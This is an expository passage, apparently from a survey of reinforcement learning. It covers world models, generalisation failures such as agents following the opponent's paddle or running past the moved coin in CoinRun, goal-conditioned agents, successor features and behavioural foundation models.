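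The problem resembles the extrapolation error of offline Q-learning and has similar remedies. A Dyna agent tries its new behaviour in the real environment and uses the results to correct its model. Dreamer 4 cannot do this during training, so it penalises its policy for moving too far from the imitation policy it started with.

### Whether an agent can reuse its model

A model that is accurate only in the states the current policy visits may be enough for learning one task, but a flexible agent needs a model that remains useful when its policy changes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, a July 2026 study by Yukuan Lu and colleagues at UC Davis, tested for this. They reproduced five agents that learn from imagined experience, froze each agent's final model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it using the agent's own method. The new policy then played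 the real game, in which scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy in Pong | New policy from frozen model | Atari games where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus (Cohen and colleagues' agent) | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

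STORM's new policy lost every point in what should have been an easy test, since the game and the goal stayed the same. The original policy had nearly always won. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of the wider comparison because it would have taken about 17 days of computing per game.

To find the models' faults, the researchers had an independent Pong player act inside them. The ball vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and in STORM's model the paddle didn't respond properly to the player's actions. Yet the games looked consistent when the models' original policies were playing.

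Lu and colleagues argue that the model in a Dyna-style agent only has to produce useful variations on the current policy's behavior, rather than simulate the environment reliably, and that new real experience keeps correcting the model. To test this, they froze the models at different points while the agents kept collecting real experience and training their policies for 50% longer than usual. If this explanation were complete, freezing the model should hurt performance, and freezing it earlier should hurt more.

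| Agent | Pong score if never frozen | Change if frozen halfway | Change if frozen at three quarters | Change if frozen at the usual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −20.0 | −22.0 | −22.0 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | −4.6 | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | −1.8 | −13.6 | −12.2 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | +5.7 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −27.6 | −8.8 | −0.4 |

Freezing the model hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and TWISTER less so, but Simulus did better with a frozen model. Freezing the model earlier did more harm only in STORM. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual correction explains part of the gap.

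Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and runs vary so much that chance could explain much of the result in individual rows, especially in the freezing test. The overall result is more reliable, because the new policy did worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons across four agents and 26 games.

STORM's new policies scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns more than 10,000 points. They had probably converged on some useless action, so a failure of policy training may have widened the gap beyond what the model's faults caused. Simulus's model was flawed but still useful, since its new policies kept more than half of the original raw score in 20 of the 26 games.

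Part of the trouble in Pong may be that the ball takes up so few pixels that a model can lose it and still reconstruct most of the image well. When Lu and colleagues gave extra weight to the ball during training, new policies improved by 6 to 12 points in four of the five models. The best average score was still only −1.0, and the method relied on a person to identify the ball as important.

Other evidence suggests that the data matter at least as much. Kim's agents also trained entirely inside fixed models, yet they reached a median of 77% of an expert's performance and outscored the expert on three games. Kim built those models from expert and random play, which covered both the later stages of each game and recovery from mistakes. Dreamer 4 likewise improved its policy inside a frozen model after learning from thousands of hours of varied human play, and it used the same model for all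 20 tasks.

A fixed model of the environment can support new learning if its training data cover the situations that the new policy will reach. This weakens the case for world models as a remedy for both data inefficiency and inflexibility, because an agent needs less experience if it concentrates on its present task, but it needs broad experience to prepare for other tasks.

### Planning instead of reinforcement learning

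LeCun thinks that agents should mostly do without reinforcement learning. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed that a machine should learn a world model by watching and then use it to plan its actions. In later talks he urged researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control. He would keep it only to correct the model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result.

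LeCun also argues against predicting pixels, because most details in a scene, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. An encoder $E$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ uses the current list and an action to predict the next one. Because there is no decoder, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same numbers and making prediction trivial. Researchers have to prevent this, for example by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder to provide the targets.

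The planner receives an image of the goal $x_{\text{goal}}$ and looks for the actions that minimise

$$\big\lVert z_H - E(x_{\text{goal}}) \big\rVert, \qquad z_0 = E(x_0), \quad z_{k+1} = P(z_k, a_k)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current image and $z_H$ is the predicted state after $H$ actions. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. A new goal requires only a new goal image, with no reward function or retraining.

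Meta tested this approach in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in those recordings, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. For these longer tasks, people also had to supply images of the intermediate steps. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models further.

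HIL-SERL's robots succeeded in every trial on harder tasks, but each policy needed hours of practice and could do only one task. V-JEPA 2 needed no practice on its tasks but was much less reliable. Planning is also slow, because the robot has to evaluate many possible sequences of actions before every movement, whereas a trained policy responds immediately.

DreamerV3 supports LeCun's view that most learning should come from prediction, but it learns to predict by reconstructing images and uses reinforcement learning to turn its predictions into a policy. Reconstruction can lose small but important details, such as the ball in Pong. A JEPA could lose them too, since an encoder that is free to drop irrelevant details may also drop important ones.

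### Whether a general agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that the behaviour of any sufficiently general agent must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. Such agents therefore cannot avoid learning a model, as some researchers had hoped. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it.

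The theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals, each made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at every goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

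$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can aim for the door to open at most $k$ times in 50 pushes or more than $k$ times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses the second goal when $k$ is small and switches to the first when $k$ is around 35. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of the probability, about 35/50. For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 when $n = 51$ and 0.02 when $n = 1{,}001$. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

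The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and chooses its actions without randomness. Richens and colleagues tested a less demanding case, with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee meaningless, but they could still recover a good model as long as the agent did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings with hidden information and randomness, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to build a model.

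The result does not apply to an agent like DQN, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model. The theorem shows that a general agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The theorem shows that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its environment works. Richens and colleagues argue that this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods, since the agent has to learn a model anyway. But building the model explicitly isn't necessarily better, because model-free training on enough different goals could produce the same knowledge as a by-product. The theorem also doesn't establish which method would need less experience.

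An agent must learn even more to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue different goals. In a fixed environment, it can pursue any goal by knowing what tends to follow each action, even if it cannot tell which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of environmental changes must also have learned what causes what.

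## Why trained agents fail when the task changes slightly

An agent trained in an unchanging environment doesn't need to learn cause and effect. It can rely on any feature that happens to accompany success, and then fail when a small change removes that feature. This is part of what critics mean by inflexibility, and it happens even when the goal stays the same.

### Easier versions of familiar games

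In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents mainly on easier versions of their games, because an agent might do badly on a harder version just because of the added difficulty. They used HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory during play, for example to recolour an object or remove an enemy.

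The researchers tested six deep agents on altered versions of the games without further training. Each agent had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The researchers also recruited people online, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The analysis covers 128 people, although the paper also gives the number as 134.

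On average, people scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The most robust deep agent was IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that learns from many copies of a game at once. Its margin over random play fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. The table gives scores on the original and altered versions of seven games.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
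| Freeway | Cars on the road stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong | The opponent stops after returning the ball | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Frostbite | The ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
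| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The maze has a different layout | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

The human gains are less certain than the agents' losses. Some games had as few as eight players, and in seven of the 13 games where people improved, the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. People always played the altered version second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen, but none of these points explains why DQN could no longer cross a road on which nothing moved.

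The study measures how much performance changes, not how good it is. IMPALA lost three quarters of its score in the red version of Breakout but still scored seven times as much as the human players did.

Some changes may also make a game easier for people but not for agents. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who has to climb to her joey, but agents learn to collect points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes those points. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO from scratch on the version without monkeys for 10 million frames, and it also scored zero. The agents' collapse in Kangaroo is therefore at least partly a failure of exploration, since they had never learned to reach the joey.

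The same test gave a different result for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. PPO scored 18.1 on the altered Pong after training on it, but −12.6 after training on the original. On the altered Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 2,228 after training on that version and 456 after training on the original. The altered versions were no harder to learn, so the agents trained on the originals must have learned something that worked only in the original games.

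### Following the paddle instead of the ball

Researchers have found that agents trained to play Pong learn to use the opponent's paddle to position their own. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. If the opponent stops moving after its shot, the agents miss the ball, even though it is still visible.

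This is hard to detect by inspecting the agent. Researchers often map the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that understood the game. As Delfosse and colleagues point out, a map shows that an object affects the network's choice but not how the network uses it. Researchers have to change the game to find that out.

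These failures occur because training never penalises the shortcut. In the original game, a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle take nearly the same actions and get nearly the same return, so training doesn't favour the first. The network may learn whichever cue is easier to pick up, and a paddle covers more pixels than the ball. More training doesn't help, because the paddle remains a reliable cue throughout.

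One proposed remedy is to give the agent a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, since people also see a scene as a set of objects. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, though some had trained for only 40 million frames. Colour changes barely affected them. Two scored 12 on the altered Pong, where PPO with ordinary images scored −15. SCoBots, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of the 15 games.

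But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, and every object-based agent scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies. A list of objects helps an agent ignore irrelevant pixels, but it also includes objects the agent shouldn't rely on, such as the opponent's paddle. The agent still has to learn which objects matter, and a single fixed game may not provide enough evidence to tell.

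### How many levels an agent needs

A natural solution is to vary the training environment until only the right cues are reliable. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how much variety this takes. It used CoinRun, a platform game built for the study, in which the agent starts at the left, runs past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

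They trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps on a fixed set of levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. They compared the small network from DQN with the deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent completed.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
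|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. With IMPALA's network, the gap in success rate between training levels and new ones fell below one percentage point after training on 8,000 levels, while with DQN's network it was still 1.7 points at 16,000. The better network may also be one reason why IMPALA was the most robust deep agent on the altered Atari games.

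Other tasks need even more variety. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, training on more levels also raised the score on the training levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels for the agent to learn skills that the harder ones require.

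These results also show data inefficiency. People who have played ten levels of a game can usually play the eleventh, but the agents needed thousands of levels before they could play new ones. Atari agents normally train on one fixed version of a game, which has even less variety than the smallest set in the table.

Cobbe and others extended the approach with Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents usually train on 200 levels of each game, or 500 in the hard mode, and then play levels from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO does significantly worse on the new levels in all 16 games.

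Agents can also generalise better from a limited set of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels, methods borrowed from image recognition, such as covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles, improved the results on new levels. Making the agents' actions more random helped more than any of these methods.

### Hidden information in a fully visible task

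To explain why randomness might help, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that new levels create a problem for reinforcement learning that ordinary supervised learning doesn't have.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a map that marks the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

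The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the formal sense. But the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read a new one, so the otters' location is hidden from it in practice. Ghosh and colleagues express this by treating the training levels as data $D$ that fit many possible environments $M$. The agent should then maximise its average return over all of them:

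$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

$J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of that environment given the training levels $D$. The agent cannot observe which environment it is in, but it can infer something about the environment from the results of its actions. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, so that the agent can try something else when its first approach fails. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the best policy on the training levels, where a well-trained agent's first approach doesn't fail.

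One experiment demonstrated the effect by turning image recognition into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is, losing a point for each wrong answer until it guesses correctly. DQN kept repeating the same wrong answer. A modified agent that moved on to its next most likely answer did as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures.

Suppose an agent must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and it assigns a 90% probability to a shirt and 10% to a coat. If it always answers "shirt", one time in ten it never finishes. If it tries "coat" after failing with "shirt", it makes only 0.1 mistakes on average. An agent without memory can't do this, so it should answer at random, choosing each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. It would then answer "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of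 the time, and make 0.6 mistakes on average.

Choosing actions with some randomness can keep an agent from repeating its mistakes. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation.

One proposed remedy trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from the group. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels during training and ended below its random starting policy, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

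The argument matters most when there are few training levels. As an agent sees more levels, fewer environments remain consistent with what it has seen, and the best policy for the training levels gets closer to the best policy overall. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where the gap between training and test performance disappears as the number of training levels grows.

### Running past the coin

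Training on thousands of levels helps only if the levels vary in the right way. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

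Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same actions and the same reward, as following the ball and following the paddle did in Pong. Flawed rewards are a separate cause of unwanted behaviour, which a later section covers.

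*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, more than ten times as many as IMPALA's network had needed to close the gap on ordinary levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The extra training levels varied the terrain and the enemies, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

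The problem shrinks quickly once training separates the coin from the end of the level. The more often the original experimenters placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coins over only the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This solution is easy when the designer knows which coincidence to remove, but a more complicated task may contain many that nobody has noticed.

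Predicting which goal an agent will learn would therefore help. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this in small mazes, where an agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, and another 96 on one goal followed by a second. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

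The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence of any feature. The training reward did not explain these preferences, since the goal's colour and shape identified it equally well.

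Agents also kept seeking features of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would strongly favour crosses but have little preference for black. Reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's preferences.

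Brown and Young also modelled these effects by describing an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulating how rewards change them. The model predicted behaviour well even for types of training it had not been fitted to. The mazes are a toy setting, and the researchers already knew to measure colour and shape. But their results show that the goal an agent learns depends in a partly predictable way on its whole training history, so checking its behaviour on the final task isn't enough to identify that goal.

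### How far varied training can go

The usual reply to these failures is that the agents trained on too little variety. In 2021, DeepMind tested this idea with XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and rules of each game. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The agents could then play games the researchers had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

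DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), had a large memory and could attempt each task several times in a row, so training rewarded it for using the early attempts to discover the rules. On new tasks with hidden rules, AdA improved within minutes, about as fast as human players, without any change to its network's weights. It set out to learn about each new task, as Ghosh and colleagues' argument implies an agent should.

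XLand and AdA are strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce rigid agents. But an XLand agent trained for 200 billion steps to become this flexible, about 4,000 times as many as DQN took to learn an Atari game. The test tasks also used the same simulated world and the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, so the results show that the agents were flexible within that world, but not how they would cope outside it.

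A suitable description of the task can reduce the variety an agent needs in training. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) worked on classical planning problems, such as stacking blocks or running a lift. They described each situation as a list of facts about objects, such as which block is on which. Their policy was a graph neural network, which passes information between related objects and can handle any number of them. They trained it on small problems and tested it on larger ones.

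In six of the ten types of problem, the policies were almost perfect. A policy trained on four to seven blocks solved every test with up to 17 blocks. Another learned to run a lift with at most eight floors and five passengers, and then handled buildings with up to 59 floors and 29 passengers. The change from training to test was much greater than in CoinRun, where the new levels were no larger than the training levels.

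The remaining four types failed for reasons that the researchers could mostly identify:

- In a delivery problem with several cities, the network could not work out whether a vehicle was in the city where its package had to go. This requires relating three things at once, and networks of this kind can only express relations between two.
- In a problem about collecting rewards on a grid, some rewards were too far away. Information travels one step per layer, and the network had 30 layers.
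- For the delivery problem and another about keys and locked doors, a simple general strategy exists, but finding the shortest solution is computationally intractable. Reinforcement learning aims for the shortest solution, and so for something that no compact policy can provide.
- In a problem about tightening nuts, the policy failed when there were more nuts or spanners than in training, apparently because training had included too few situations from which success was no longer possible.

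Ståhlberg and colleagues corrected some of these faults. They added a fact about whether each package was in the right city, and rewarded the policy for reaching the goal without going in circles rather than for reaching it quickly. The policy then solved every delivery problem. They conclude that the failures had little to do with reinforcement learning itself. This is true of the network's limits, but the policies also failed because they were trained to find the shortest solution and saw too few dead ends in training.

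Unlike most agents, the planning policies also had a list of relevant facts written by people and a model of each problem that supplied the possible next situations to choose from. A robot with a camera would have to learn both, and could pick up shortcuts in the process.

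## Giving a trained agent a new goal or new tasks

An agent that copes with every change in its environment may still be unable to pursue a new goal. A model-free policy is trained to choose the actions that earn the most of one particular reward. If the designer changes that reward, the agent normally has to train again, even though its environment works exactly as before. Lake and colleagues criticised DQN for this in Frostbite.

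One approach is to prepare the agent for many goals in advance, so that it can switch between them without further training. The other is to keep training it as its tasks change, but neural networks tend to forget old skills and may eventually stop learning.

### Making the goal an input

The simplest way to prepare an agent for many goals is to give its network the current goal as an input. In 2015 DeepMind proposed replacing the value function $V(s;\theta)$ with $V(s,g;\theta)$, where $g$ describes the goal, such as a position for a robot's hand. An earlier system had kept a separate value function for each goal, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A single network can apply what it learns about reaching one place to reaching others, including places it was never trained to reach.

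However, if the reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, an untrained agent learns little because it almost never gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. Suppose a robot tries to push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B. The algorithm also stores the attempt with B as the goal, so the failure becomes a correct example of how to reach B. With this method, learning many goals could even be easier than learning one.

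Kurenkov argued in The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* that a goal should be a standard input, because people usually know what they are trying to do when they learn a skill. He complained in 2018 that DeepMind's paper proposing this had only 72 citations, while its DQN paper, published the same year, had 2,906.

The method works best when the agent can check the goal by looking at a single state. This is possible for "Die as quickly as possible", one of Lake and colleagues' alternative goals for Frostbite, but "Touch every ice floe exactly once" requires a state that also records which floes the player has touched. A goal state also can't express a trade-off, such as working quickly but using little energy.

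### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handled trade-offs by separating what happens from how much it matters. They wrote the reward for each step as a weighted sum, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The features $\phi$ describe what happened, for instance how much food and water the agent found, and the weights $w$ describe the current goal. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can come out of the sum of future rewards:

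$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The agent can learn them as it learns ordinary values, with features in place of rewards. When the goal changes, only $w$ changes.

Suppose an agent at a fork has learned one policy for finding food and another for finding water. The table shows what it expects to collect.

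| First step | Policy it follows afterwards | $\psi$ (food, water) | Value when hungry, $w=(1,0)$ | Value when thirsty, $w=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Food | (8, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| Right | Food | (5, 6) | 5 | 6 |
| Left | Water | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| Right | Water | (1, 9) | 1 | 9 |

If the agent had only the food policy, it would go left when hungry and right when thirsty, without any new training. But it would find only 6 units of water, because $\psi$ is calculated as if the agent goes back to looking for food after the first step. Changing $w$ re-evaluates an old policy for the new goal but doesn't find the best new policy.

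Barreto and colleagues therefore keep several policies and choose whichever action has the highest value under any of them. Suppose food and water now matter equally, so $w=(1,1)$. The food policy alone would go left and earn 9, and the water policy alone would go right and earn 10. The highest value in the table is now 11, for going right and then looking for food. Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent choosing this way at every step earns at least the highest value, so it can do better than any of its old policies.

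They also proved a limit on how much this agent loses compared with the best policy for the new goal:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

The $w_j$ are the goals the agent has already learned, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the agent's value estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\phi_{\max}=1$, no estimation error and a known goal at a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 20, while no return can exceed 100 if $w$ has length 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the new goal is close to an old one.

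In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three kinds of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, a method using successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused whole policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the information it needed for the new goals.

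### One representation for every reward

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which aim to remove the need to choose features by hand. The method starts from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, which describes how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying that time by the reward in each state and adding up the results gives the value of the action for any reward function.

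A table of every pair of states would be far too large, so two networks approximate it:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

$F$ summarises where an action leads, $B$ summarises how to reach a state, and $\rho(s')$ is how common the state is in the data. Both networks output $d$ numbers. The task code $z$, also $d$ numbers, tells the policy $\pi_z$ what to pursue. For a reward function $r$, multiplying $M$ by $r$ and summing over states gives

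$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

During training, the algorithm picks many codes and improves the policy for each, without any reward from a designer. A user with a new goal only has to calculate the reward for a sample of stored states and take the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$. If the approximation were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal whatever the reward.

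In practice it cannot be exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that $d$ would have to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint positions. With a smaller $d$, different rewards can produce the same code and therefore the same policy, and for some rewards the value estimates are arbitrarily wrong. The proof doesn't show how often people would want such rewards.

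Zheng and colleagues also found that training may not converge, because the policy depends on $F$ and $F$ depends on the policy. They proposed learning the representation for one fixed policy and then improving on that policy once. This simpler method is less ambitious, but it scored 24% higher on average than the original across ten sets of simulated control tasks. The original method evidently performs much worse in practice than it should in theory.

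Finding the right code can also be difficult. Many methods fit the new reward as a weighted sum of learned features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the usual fitting procedure is guaranteed to give an optimal policy only if that sum can reproduce the reward exactly. Bagot and Lefort (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that a user may be unable to calculate rewards for stored states. If the reward is a person's reaction, for example, the agent has to act to discover it. They propose that the agent explore using the model's own policies.

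### How close general agents come to specialists

Researchers call an agent that can take on many tasks in this way a behavioural foundation model. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. They combined forward-backward training with about 29 hours of recorded human movement, which kept the policies close to things people do. They compared it with agents trained from scratch for each task. The table gives Meta Motivo's score as a percentage of those agents' score.

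| Task | Base model, 25 million parameters | Largest model, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising a reward | 61% | 72% |
| Reaching a pose, average closeness | 69% | 84% |
| Reaching a pose, success rate | 48% | 67% |
| Following an unfamiliar movement, accuracy | 80% | 96% |
| Following an unfamiliar movement, success rate | 88% | 89% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report an average score of 73.4% for the base model. Four of the seven scores in that average measure how well the model follows movements, which it does best, so the average overstates how well it handles new rewards.

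The comparison also puts Meta Motivo at a disadvantage in some respects. On rewards and poses, the specialist's score is the best of five training runs, while Meta Motivo's is an average. The base model trained for 30 million steps, or about 12 days of simulated time. If separate agents for the 45 rewards and 50 poses each trained for that long, they would need 95 times as much experience in total. Human judges found that Meta Motivo carried out the reward tasks about as often as the specialists did, and considered its movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons. Some of the specialists' extra reward may therefore have come from unwanted movements.

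Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements, such as those on the ground, that differ from the recordings it was trained on. It senses only its own body, so it can't navigate around obstacles or handle objects.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a real humanoid robot. A single policy followed dances, moved into requested poses and responded to simple rewards for speed or arm height. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. The paper doesn't compare the policy with policies trained for single tasks on the real robot. In simulation, the policy prepared for the real robot was 2% worse at following movements and 26% worse at maximising rewards than a version that had full information and unchanging physics. Both systems are therefore still clearly weak at maximising new rewards, which is the most direct test of whether an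 agent can change its goal.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

Changing the task code selects among behaviours the network already has. To learn a new behaviour, the agent has to change its weights, which can go wrong in two ways.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on a new task. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on the new one changes them in whatever way reduces the errors on that task. Unless the old task is still in the training data, nothing preserves the old answers. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network may remember its old tasks perfectly but learns a new one less well than a newly initialized network would.

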